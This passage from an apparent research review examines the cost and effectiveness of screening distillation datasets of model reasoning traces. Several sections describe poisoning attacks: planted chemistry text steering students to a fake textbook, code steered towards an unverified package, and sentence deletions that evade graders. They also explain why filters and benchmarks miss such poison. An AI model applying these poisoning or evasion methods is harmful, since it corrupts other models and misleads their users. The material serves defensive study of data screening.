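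Both studies report only average ratings, not how many altered traces a given threshold would catch. Hartman and colleagues also measured the more visible damage, which allows a rough estimate for that kind. They call a trace degenerate if one token repeats at least ten times in a row or if more than half of its four-token sequences are repeats. At a medium setting of Antidistillation Sampling, 59.5% of traces were degenerate, compared with 1.0% of the originals. A short program that dropped degenerate traces would therefore catch about 60% of the altered traces and wrongly reject 1% of the originals, which is much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did on poisoned chemistry.

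The researchers then tested an alteration that leaves no such signs. It deletes sentences that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning, mostly ones in which the model plans, expresses doubt or checks itself. After ten deletions per trace, only 0.7% of the MATH traces were degenerate, and the judge's average rating was 4.05. On GSM8K, ten deletions lowered the rating from 4.89 to 3.12, because the traces are shorter and the same amount of tampering is easier to notice.

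Deletion is particularly hard for step-level graders to catch because it leaves no bad step to find. It also does less damage than rewriting, and it did not lower students' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions.

### Poisoned reasoning often fails to change the answer

Some poisoned traces that get past a filter do little harm. Foerster and colleagues tried to train their student, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, to solve a different problem from the one in the question. They altered only the reasoning in the training data and left the questions and final answers correct.

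The student's reasoning changed much more often than its answers. As the poisoned share of the training data rose from 5.7% to 17.4%, the share of test questions on which the reasoning drifted to another problem rose from 10.25% to 63.75%. The share of answers affected rose only from 3.25% to 14%, and reached 19.25% in the most successful variant. Neither the reasoning nor the answers changed when a smaller share of the data was poisoned.

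The student's reasoning sometimes pointed out the discrepancy and returned to the original problem. More often, the student finished the wrong problem in its reasoning and then answered the original one. The researchers suggest that it learned to do this from the training data, which paired every poisoned trace with a correct answer to the original question. The student could learn to ignore the poisoned part of its reasoning when it wrote the answer.

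The chemistry attack changed most of the relevant answers with a poisoned share of only 1%, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two attacks had different goals. Foerster and colleagues tried to replace an answer that the student could work out and that its training data supported. The chemistry attack made the student recommend a book in response to an open question that the training data never answered.

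Results from Chaudhari and colleagues fit this explanation. Their attempts to make the student repeat a false claim about chemistry, which competes with what the model has already learned, succeeded 34% to 43% of the time, about half the rate for the textbook. Steering programs towards the unverified package, which requires only a small change to familiar code, worked 98% of the time. Attacks that add content without contradicting anything are the hardest for a correctness grader to notice, and they also seem most likely to affect the student.

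### Untested: process reward models on poisoned traces

All of these tests used judges or simple statistics, and there appears to be no published test of a PRM on poisoned traces. Blagoev and colleagues say in a footnote that their attacks would succeed even if the reward scored individual steps, because such rewards do not assess every word. They did not report an experiment testing this.

Indirect evidence suggests that current PRMs would do badly at catching content that is out of place but not wrong. The closest equivalent in mathematics is a redundant step. In PRMBench, the Qwen team's larger PRM missed almost all redundant steps, while GPT-4o as a judge caught most of them.

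A PRM with different labels might do better, as PathFinder-PRM did on redundant steps. Developers could also train a PRM on examples of planted content, although it might recognise only the kinds of attack in its training data.

Even if a PRM gave the planted step a low score, the filter would need a rule as sensitive as judging each trace by its lowest step score to act on it, and that rule discards many sound long traces. Suppose 10 of 1,000 traces are poisoned, every trace has 100 steps, and each sound step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. The filter would discard more than 600 clean traces to remove at most ten poisoned ones.

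## What does it cost to screen a whole corpus?

Grading one trace costs roughly a hundredth of a cent with a small PRM, between half a cent and 36 cents with a judge that writes out its evaluation, and about $15 with a human expert. For a dataset of 1,000 traces, even the most expensive judge costs a few hundred dollars. For a dataset of millions, the choice of grader can determine whether screening is affordable. The PRM and judge costs are estimates, which readers can recalculate for other lengths and prices.

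### How much text there is to grade

Chaudhari and colleagues list the sizes of popular public datasets and warn that the number and length of the traces make checking them very costly. The table adds OpenThoughts3, a newer dataset from *Open Thoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025). The token counts are estimates based on DeltaBench's average of 4,418 tokens per trace.

| Dataset | Records | Estimated tokens |
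|---|---|---|
| s1K | 1,000 | 4 million |
| Bespoke-Stratos-17k | 17,000 | 75 million |
| OpenThoughts-114k | 228,000 | 1 billion |
| OpenR1-Math-220k | 450,000 | 2 billion |
| OpenThoughts3-1.2M | 1.2 million | 5.3 billion |
| OpenMathReasoning | 5.7 million | 25 billion |

Record counts can overstate the size of a dataset. The table lists twice as many records for OpenThoughts-114k as the 114,000 questions with answers that Guha and colleagues describe, perhaps because the hosting site counts two copies. Removing duplicates before grading keeps a developer from paying to grade the same record twice.

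Nvidia's OpenMathReasoning dataset contains 3.2 million reasoning traces, 1.7 million solutions that also run Python code, and 566,000 examples of a model picking the best of several solutions (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025, *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*).

However, 4,418 tokens probably underestimates the length of its traces, which could be up to 16,384 tokens long. Guha and colleagues found that a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 7,817 tokens on the contest problems it solved correctly. The two inaccuracies roughly cancel, since 3.2 million traces of 7,900 tokens also come to 25 billion tokens.

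### Reading everything once with a PRM

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. For P parameters and D tokens,

operations = 2 × P × D

A 7-billion-parameter PRM needs about 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations to read 25 billion tokens. An H100, a common data-centre chip, would take about 245 hours at an assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Renting it at an assumed $3 an hour would cost about $735. A 72-billion-parameter PRM would take about 2,500 hours and cost $7,600.

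The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which adds little at this length but grows with longer traces. It also applies only if the PRM can process a whole trace at once. The Qwen team's smaller PRM accepts only 4,096 tokens, so a developer would have to split many traces into overlapping pieces and process some of the text twice.

A generative PRM takes more compute because it writes as well as reads, and models use a chip less efficiently when they write. If we also assume that one H100 produces 5,000 tokens a second by checking many traces in parallel, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes 8,000 tokens per trace needs about 2,500 hours, ten times as long as the plain PRM.

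### What a judge costs

Companies that sell access to models charge separately for the tokens a model reads and writes. With prices per million tokens, the cost of judging N traces is

cost = N × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

Tang and colleagues trained two critics, the more verbose of which averaged 8,000 tokens per critique. At that length, a judge would generate 46 billion tokens to screen OpenMathReasoning, nearly twice as many as the dataset contains.

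The table uses late-2026 prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Anthropic halves its prices for batch jobs, which return results later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page about a slightly older model, describes the same discount. The last two columns are estimates for 5.7 million traces.

| Judge | Input / output price | Standard cost | Batch cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $2.03 million | $1.01 million |
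| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $1.01 million | $506,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $506,000 | $253,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $25,300 | $12,700 |

Smaller datasets are much more manageable. Screening the 114,000 distinct records of OpenThoughts-114k with Opus 5.5 would cost about $10,000 at the batch price.

Output makes up 90% of each bill, so the best way to save money is to have the judge write less. If Opus 5.5 returned only a verdict, the batch cost would fall to about $50,000, but judges find more errors when they write out their checks. Moshkov and colleagues worked with models that pick the best of several solutions. When they trained these models to write only a summary of the comparison, of at most 2,048 tokens, accuracy fell by 1–2%. With 2,048 tokens of output per trace, the Opus bill would be about $167,000. However, those models compared short summaries of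 solutions, which is easier than finding one bad step in a long trace.

Haiku 5.5 costs a fortieth as much as Opus 5.5, so a developer could afford to check each trace several times. Naik and colleagues made small models much more accurate by combining 12 calls with varied prompts. Twelve Haiku calls per trace would cost about $152,000 at the batch price, less than a third of the cost of one Opus call per trace. Naik and colleagues did not test Haiku, so a developer would first have to try this on labelled traces.

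### Grading section by section

A judge called once per section has to reread everything before that section. If a trace has S sections of equal length, the judge reads

(1 + 2 + … + S) / S = (S + 1) / 2

times the length of the trace. For 16 sections that is 8.5 times, or 214 billion tokens for the whole dataset. For 100 paragraphs it would be 50.5 times.

Prompt caching removes most of this cost. The provider stores text that the model has already processed and charges less when a later call starts with the same text. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and 0.05 times the input price to reuse it. Each trace is stored once, and the judge then rereads 7.5 times its length, so the input costs 1.25 + 7.5 × 0.05 = 1.625 times as much as reading the trace once without caching. The table shows the estimated cost of the input alone.

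| Claude Opus 5.5 | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Standard price | $856,000 | $164,000 |
| Batch price | $428,000 | $82,000 |

The $82,000 is a best case, because a batch job may not process all the calls for a trace within five minutes of each other. Storing the text for an hour costs twice the input price and would raise the total to about $120,000.

Caching doesn't make output cheaper. If the judge writes 500 tokens about each of the 16 sections, the output adds $456,000 at the batch price. Caching then lowers the total by 39%, from $884,000 to $538,000.

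### Human checking

Having people check 5.7 million traces would cost about $86 million at the $15 per trace that DeltaBench paid for its labels. It would take more than 14 million hours at the pace of Hard2Verify's experts. People can therefore check only a small sample.

### Grading only what passes an answer check

A developer who plans to discard every trace with a wrong answer can save money by checking answers before paying a judge to read the traces. Moshkov and colleagues started with 5.2 million reasoning traces, and their answer check left 3.2 million. Having Opus 5.5 judge only those, instead of all 5.2 million, would save about $178,000 at the batch price.

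The real saving would probably be larger because wrong answers tend to come with longer traces. Guha and colleagues found that the small distilled model's incorrect responses to the same set of contest problems averaged 18,198 tokens, more than twice the length of its correct ones.

Passing the check is weaker evidence that a solution is correct when the problem has no reference answer. Moshkov and colleagues had no reference answer for 350,000 of their 540,000 problems, including 260,000 that they had converted from proofs, so they treated the most common answer among the generated solutions as correct. If most solutions to a problem reach the same wrong answer, the check keeps them and discards the correct ones. A developer who can judge only part of the dataset might start with the problems without reference answers.

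### A cheap grader before an expensive one

Another way to save money is to have a PRM score every trace and send only the ones it flags to a strong judge. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 traces are flawed. At its usual threshold, the PRM flags 80% of the flawed traces and 10% of the sound ones, as in the example at the start. At a more cautious threshold, it flags 95% of the flawed traces and 40% of the sound ones. The judge rejects 90% of the flawed traces it receives and 10% of the sound ones. These rates are made up, and the example assumes that the two graders' errors are independent. The last row estimates the cost for 5.7 million traces with Opus 5.5 as the judge, at the batch price.

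| | Judge reads everything | PRM first, usual threshold | PRM first, cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces the judge reads | 10,000 | 2,400 | 5,100 |
| Flawed traces the judge never sees | 0 | 400 | 100 |
| Flawed traces left in the dataset | 200 | 560 | 290 |
| Sound traces discarded | 800 | 80 | 320 |
| Estimated cost | $506,000 | $122,000 | $259,000 |

With the usual threshold, two stages cost about a quarter as much as judging everything and discard far fewer sound traces, because both graders have to object before a trace is lost. But the PRM accepts 400 flawed traces, and they go straight into the dataset. Even a perfect judge could not remove them, because it never reads them. If r₁ and r₂ are the recalls of the two graders, the combined recall is

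r = r₁ × r₂

which can never be higher than r₁. Here it is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. The first grader therefore needs a cautious threshold, even if that sends many sound traces to the judge.

A real PRM and judge probably miss some of the same flawed traces. The ones a PRM misses are likely to be subtle, so the judge would also miss them more often than average. Judging every trace would then gain less than the table suggests.

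The limit is more serious on difficult material, such as the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers but wrong steps. The Qwen team's smaller PRM located the error in just over half of them, and any it passed as sound would never reach a judge placed after it.

Two-stage screening is a poor defence against poisoned traces. If the PRM flags poisoned traces as rarely as sound ones, 90% of the poisoned traces would never reach the judge at the example's usual threshold.

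Discarding sound traces also adds to the cost, because the developer has already paid to generate them with a teacher model. To compare answer filters on datasets of equal size, Guha and colleagues used the teacher to generate 63,200 answers for each filter, twice the 31,600 they trained on.

### Estimating the error rate from a sample

Before screening everything, a developer can check a random sample to find out whether the dataset has a problem worth paying to fix. For a sample of n traces in which a share p is flawed, the 95% margin of error is about

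± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

If 20% of traces are flawed, a sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. The margin barely depends on the size of the dataset, so the same sample size works about as well for 5.7 million records as for 100,000. Labeling the sample would cost $15,000 with human annotators at DeltaBench's rate, or about $90 with Opus 5.5.

A judge's raw count needs correcting because the judge makes mistakes. If it flags a share q of the sample, has recall r and wrongly flags a share f of sound traces, the estimated flawed share is

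p = (q − f) / (r − f)

The judge in the example above would flag 26% of all traces. With r = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the formula gives 0.16 / 0.8, which is the true 20%. Both r and f have to come from human-labelled traces, ideally from the same dataset.

Sampling can also reveal what a two-stage filter has missed. In the example with the usual threshold, the PRM accepts 7,600 traces, of which 400 (5.3%) are flawed. A random sample of 1,000 accepted traces would contain about 53 flawed ones. If a careful check of the sample finds many more than that, the developer can tighten the PRM's threshold before running the second stage.

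A sample is much less useful for ruling out rare poison. If a perfect checker finds no poisoned traces among 1,000, the developer can be 95% confident only that the poisoned share is below about 0.3%. A dataset of 5.7 million records could still contain up to about 17,000 poisoned traces.

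## Does filtering make the trained model better?

The evidence is mixed. In the largest set of experiments, checking answers and having a judge approve solutions brought no consistent benefit. In a smaller study, a student model trained on data selected by a PRM designed for long traces did much better than one trained on randomly selected data.

### What a fair test needs

Filtering removes errors from a dataset, but it also makes the dataset smaller and often easier, because a teacher model makes most of its mistakes on hard problems. To isolate the effect of a filter, researchers need to train the same student, with the same settings, on two equally large sets from the same pool, one selected by the filter and the other chosen at random.

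Comparing sets with the same number of traces still leaves some noise. The traces can differ in length, and longer ones give the student more text to learn from. Popular benchmarks are also small. AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems a year, so one extra right answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

A student trained on a filtered set can outperform one trained on a random set of the same size and still do worse than one trained on the whole dataset. A developer with a fixed dataset therefore needs both comparisons.

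### OpenThoughts: answer filters against random choice

Guha and colleagues made both comparisons when they designed the third OpenThoughts dataset. For each of mathematics, code and science, they generated 63,200 answers with the teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, at 16 per question. They then applied a filter and trained the student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 31,600 of the answers that passed.

For "judge approval", GPT-4o-mini read each question and answer and decided whether the answer was correct. For "majority answer", it kept the answers that agreed with the most common one. The "style classifier" was a small program trained to tell DeepSeek-R1's writing from GPT-4o-mini's. None of the filters graded individual steps. The table gives the student's average score on eight benchmarks for each subject of the training data.

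| Filter | Code data | Mathematics data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all 63,200 answers) | 42.2 | 41.9 | 38.3 |
| Random choice | 39.8 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| Judge approval | 40.7 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| Majority answer | 41.3 | 41.0 | 35.7 |
| Style classifier | 42.3 | 40.7 | 36.8 |
| Eight shortest answers per question | 42.0 | 41.1 | 36.2 |
| Eight longest answers per question | 41.0 | 40.5 | 37.5 |
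| No long paragraphs | 30.3 | 38.0 | 35.9 |

The standard errors are 0.3 to 0.5 points. Judge approval did slightly better than random choice on code and worse on the other two subjects. Most filters beat random choice on code, including both choosing the shortest answers and choosing the longest, so the random set may have been weak by chance. A bad filter can do serious harm. Removing answers with long paragraphs (last row) lowered the code score by almost ten points.

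No filter clearly beat training on all the answers, although the unfiltered set was twice as large. Guha and colleagues concluded that the benefit of filtering did not justify losing so many examples, and they left answer filtering out of OpenThoughts3. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on the dataset's 1.2 million records averaged 55.3 on 12 benchmarks, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Unfiltered answers can therefore produce a strong student, but the researchers did not train a student on filtered answers at full scale.

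### Verification and student size

Verification seemed to help a large student model but hurt a small one when Guha and colleagues revisited their first dataset, OpenThoughts-114k. They had originally checked its mathematics answers against known results and its programs against unit tests, and they now compared students trained on the verified and unverified versions.

| Student | Verified data | Unverified data |
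|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 41.9 | 45.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 64.5 | 62.1 |

The gaps are several times the standard errors and are in the same direction in mathematics, code and science. But the unverified version may also be larger, because it includes traces that verification would have removed.

Three further tests show how much the details matter:

- Removing proof questions, whose answers are hard to check automatically, lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's average from 41.9 to 39.4. Almost all of the drop came from programming benchmarks, where the standard error was large, so this may be noise.
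- Two ways of checking mathematics answers gave very different students. A language model passed 114,000 records, and the Math-Verify program passed 83,000. The first student scored 44.0% on AIME 2025 and the second 22.7%. The smaller dataset may explain part of the gap, and Math-Verify probably also rejected many right answers in unusual formats.
- For code, GPT-4o-mini wrote a unit test for each Python answer. With 16,000 examples in each set, the student trained on answers that passed did worse than one trained on random answers on all three programming benchmarks, for example 36.0 against 38.5 on LiveCodeBench.

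### ReasonFlux-PRM: choosing the best thousand traces

Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, come closest to testing a PRM as a filter for long reasoning traces. They first used four existing PRMs to score 59,000 traces from a Gemini reasoning model. For each PRM, they trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the 1,000 traces with the highest mean step scores. Two of the four resulting models did no better overall than a model trained on randomly chosen traces, and none matched one trained on s1K, a human-curated set of 1,000 examples.

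The researchers attribute this to the PRMs' training data, which consist of polished solutions rather than thinking traces with branching, backtracking and revised assumptions. When the Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored only the final response after the trace, its selection improved slightly.

They then trained their own PRM on 10,000 traces with their final responses. The target score for each step combines three measures:

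- *alignment*, the similarity in meaning between the step and the corresponding step of the final response
- *quality*, GPT-4o's rating of the step's logic
- *coherence*, how much better the step fits the previous one than steps from unrelated traces do

A further target covers the trace as a whole. GPT-4o extracts the general strategy from the trace and response, another model tries to solve the problem several times with that strategy, and the target is the share of right answers. When the finished PRM selects data, it predicts both kinds of score and combines them as

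score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T + αq

where r₁ to r_T are the step scores, q is the score for the whole trace, and α sets its weight.

The table compares students trained on 1,000 examples each. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| How the examples were chosen | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 13.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 | 33.3 |
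| Skywork PRM, 7 billion parameters | 13.3 | 13.3 | 71.8 | 37.9 |
| Random choice | 16.7 | 20.0 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen team's PRM, 7 billion parameters | 26.7 | 20.0 | 73.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen team's PRM, 72 billion parameters | 33.3 | 26.7 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| The same PRM, final response only | 36.7 | 26.7 | 77.8 | 40.9 |
| Human-curated (s1K) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM, 7 billion parameters | 40.0 | 33.3 | 84.8 | 47.5 |

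Training on traces selected by ReasonFlux-PRM beat training on randomly chosen traces by 13 to 23 points. On MATH500, a student trained on the 1,000 traces it selected also did better than one trained on all 59,000. No filter in the OpenThoughts experiments clearly beat training on the unfiltered data.

The lead over s1K is less certain, since on AIME 2024 it amounts to two problems. The best row also seems to combine scores from two settings of α. With α at 0.8, the student scored 40.0 on AIME 2024 and 83.6 on MATH500, and with α at 1.0 it scored 33.3 and 84.8. The gains on MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond are more convincing because those tests are larger, with 500 and 198 questions.

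It is also unclear whether the PRM helped by catching errors, because a mean over steps hardly changes when one step in a long trace is wrong. Two of the three step measures concern similarity in meaning, and lowering α to 0.1 cut the AIME 2025 score to 6.7. The PRM may mostly have selected traces with a clear, reusable strategy.

### Learning from wrong answers

*Shape of Thought* compares three kinds of solutions: correct ones written by people, ones written by a larger model, Gemma-2-27B-IT, that reach the right answer, and ones by the same model that reach a wrong answer. The table gives the best accuracy that a 2-billion-parameter Gemma student reached during training. MBPP is a set of short Python problems, and the goal in Countdown is to make a target number from given numbers.

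| Task | Human-written, correct | Model-written, wrong answer | Model-written, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| MATH | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MBPP | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Countdown | none available | 16% | 36% |

Training on wrong-answer traces gave better results than training on correct human solutions on all three tasks that have both. But an answer check selects right-answer traces over wrong-answer ones (the last two columns), and the right-answer traces gave better results on every task except GSM8K. The GSM8K comparison used only 594 examples of each kind because the teacher rarely got those problems wrong.

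The final answer was also a poor indicator of whether the reasoning was sound. The researchers read ten of the teacher's solutions with correct answers and ten with wrong answers. Four of the solutions with correct answers were fundamentally flawed, while six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems. One solution to a counting problem counted some cases twice and missed others, yet arrived at the correct total of 9.

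To measure how much bad reasoning a student model tolerates, researchers had the teacher model write completely flawed solutions to MATH problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas. They then mixed controlled amounts of these with solutions that reached the right answer.

| Share of flawed solutions | Student's accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
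| 100% | 8% |

The student scored 12% before training, so training only on flawed solutions made it worse. The drop at 25% is a reason to filter out traces this bad. Most process errors in real datasets are much milder, though, and the experiment does not show how much they lower the student's score.

Training on wrong answers instead of right ones made even less difference in a later, larger experiment. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 48,000 solutions from Qwen3-4B and trained student models on either the 22,222 with right answers or the 25,778 with wrong ones. On mathematics, the students trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right answers. The wrong-answer set was 16% larger, which may have helped a little.

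Yu and colleagues argue that student models mainly learn how to organise a long solution, using knowledge they already have. Students trained on wrong answers improved even on the problems in their training set, where copying the errors would have lowered their scores. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) also reports that unfiltered data produced better students than right-answer traces alone. It cites earlier work in which shuffling or deleting steps did more harm than wrong answers.

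However, some traces with correct answers make the student model considerably worse. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares traces that a model wrote with and without seeing the answer. The student trained on traces written with the answer visible scored 16.2 points lower on MATH500. Most of the harm came from traces that stated the answer early instead of deriving it. An answer check would pass all of these traces, and a PRM might too, because the early statement is true.

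### Filtering a teacher's guidance by progress

Filtering can also apply to a teacher's feedback. In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates the traces, and training moves its probability for each token closer to the teacher's. This penalises a useful step if the teacher would have generated something else.

Yang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, remove feedback that conflicts with progress towards the answer. They use the Monte Carlo method, with eight continuations by the student after each segment. The progress made in segment m is

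progress = Sₘ − Sₘ₋₁

where Sₘ is the share of right answers after that segment. If a segment with more progress also disagrees more with the teacher than one with less, the two signals conflict. The method then masks the feedback on the segments with the worst conflicts, up to 30% of them.

One problem involves a triangle with sides 5, 5 and 8. The student's trace briefly turned to sides of 5, 8 and 8, which lowered its estimated chance of success by 0.125, and then returned to the correct triangle, which raised it by 0.625. The correction differed more from the teacher's predictions than the error did, so ordinary distillation would have penalised the correction more.

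With a 1.5-billion-parameter student, the method raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 32.6% to 35.1%. With another student and teacher, the gain was only 0.4 points. When the researchers raised the limit on masking to 50%, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 19.2%, compared with 28.3% for unfiltered distillation. Accuracy fell to 17.5% when they skipped a step that merges neighbouring segments to reduce noise.

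These results support selective masking, but they do not show that it tests correctness, because the method measures the chance of success. It also requires known answers and a teacher that can score the student's text, so a developer cannot apply it directly to a downloaded dataset.

### Why the results conflict

The evidence is mostly against the idea that the results are weak because filters remove too many different problems. Yu and colleagues trained student models on correct answers to between 500 and 16,000 problems, sampling more answers per problem when there were fewer problems, and accuracy stayed almost the same. In the OpenThoughts experiments, code questions from the two best sources produced a better student than questions from 16 sources.

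Losing hard problems probably does more harm. Guha and colleagues compared ways of choosing questions before generating any traces. For mathematics, choosing the questions to which GPT-4.1-mini wrote the longest responses gave an average score of 41.9, compared with 35.2 for random choice. For code, choosing the questions that a model rated hardest gave 43.0, compared with 39.7 for random choice. These gains are larger than almost any from answer filters. But the difficulty ratings made no real difference for mathematics, so the right measure depends on the subject.

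*Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) also favours difficult and varied traces. Its selection method beat existing ones by up to 1.7%.

Step-level filters that score a trace by the minimum or product of its step scores tend to drop long traces. When Guha and colleagues removed all traces above 2,048 tokens, the student model's performance fell by a third. The cut also shrank the dataset, but higher limits did less harm. A filter that rejects sound traces because they are long could therefore harm the student more than leaving the errors in would.

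Model-written solutions may make better training data than human ones because their style is more familiar to the student. *Shape of Thought* tested this by having the teacher paraphrase the human solutions without changing their content. Accuracy on MATH rose from 17% to 20% for the 2-billion-parameter student and from 30% to 37% for a 9-billion-parameter one. The paraphrases were only slightly more predictable to the smaller model (perplexity 3.87 instead of 4.00), so they may also have helped in other ways.

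Familiarity helps only up to a point. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, trained five students on traces from 11 teachers. The best traces contained tokens that the student considered unlikely but still ranked near the top of its predictions. They capture this with the ratio

RSR = (sum of token ranks) / (sum of −log p)

where p is the probability the student gives each token, the likeliest token has rank 1, and lower ratios are better. The ratio predicted a student's results well, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, similarly choose traces by how quickly the student can learn from them, and report better results than other selection methods.

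A correctness grader does not measure any of this, so it may keep a sound trace that teaches a particular student model little. But style cannot explain the OpenThoughts results, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the answers in the filtering experiments.

Student size is a weaker explanation. The verification experiment suggests that larger students benefit more from correct data, but *Shape of Thought* found a larger benefit for the smaller student. Training on right-answer traces instead of wrong-answer ones raised MATH scores by four points for the 2-billion-parameter student and by two for the 9-billion-parameter one. Neither study varies size enough to settle the question.

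Grader error affects how well filtering works. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in the OpenThoughts experiments, missed half of the faulty sections in DeltaBench, and most of its flags were false alarms. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, PRMs that were better at finding errors generally selected better training data. A current judge might therefore do better than GPT-4o-mini. But more accurate answer checks would not change the finding that models learn almost as well from traces with wrong answers as from traces with right ones.

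The two main studies also used filters for different purposes. Zou and colleagues used ReasonFlux-PRM to keep the best 1.7% of a pool, while the OpenThoughts filters produced a training set half the size of the pool. If a fifth of the traces are flawed, removing them leaves most of the dataset unchanged, whereas keeping only the top 1.7% can change what kind of traces it mostly contains. The success of ReasonFlux-PRM is therefore better evidence that filters can pick a good small training set than that they can improve a large one by cleaning it.

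Step-level grading seems most useful for removing long traces that have right answers but contain bad steps, and none of these experiments isolates that case. A direct test would start with traces that have passed an answer check, drop those that a strong judge rejects, and compare a student trained on the rest with one trained on an equally large random set of traces of similar length and difficulty.

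### A higher score does not mean cleaner data

Most of these benchmarks check only final answers, or whether a program passes its tests, so a filter could improve a student's reasoning without raising its score. Conversely, in the medical study described at the start, distillation raised the student's accuracy while its reasoning got worse. Jiang and colleagues found the largest deterioration on questions the student got wrong both before and after training, where the share of false steps rose from 49.4% to 74.8%.

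A benchmark gain is even weaker evidence that a dataset contains no planted content. In the chemistry attack, for example, the poisoned student outscored the untrained model. Mathematics and science benchmarks contain no questions about which textbook to buy, so the student has no occasion to recommend the fake one.

Strict selection does not lower the share of poisoned traces if the planted text does not affect the PRM's scores. Suppose 1% of a pool of 59,000 traces is poisoned. The best 1,000 traces will then contain about ten poisoned ones, the same proportion that made the chemistry attack work. A student trained on them could gain 16 points on MATH500 and still learn the attacker's recommendation.
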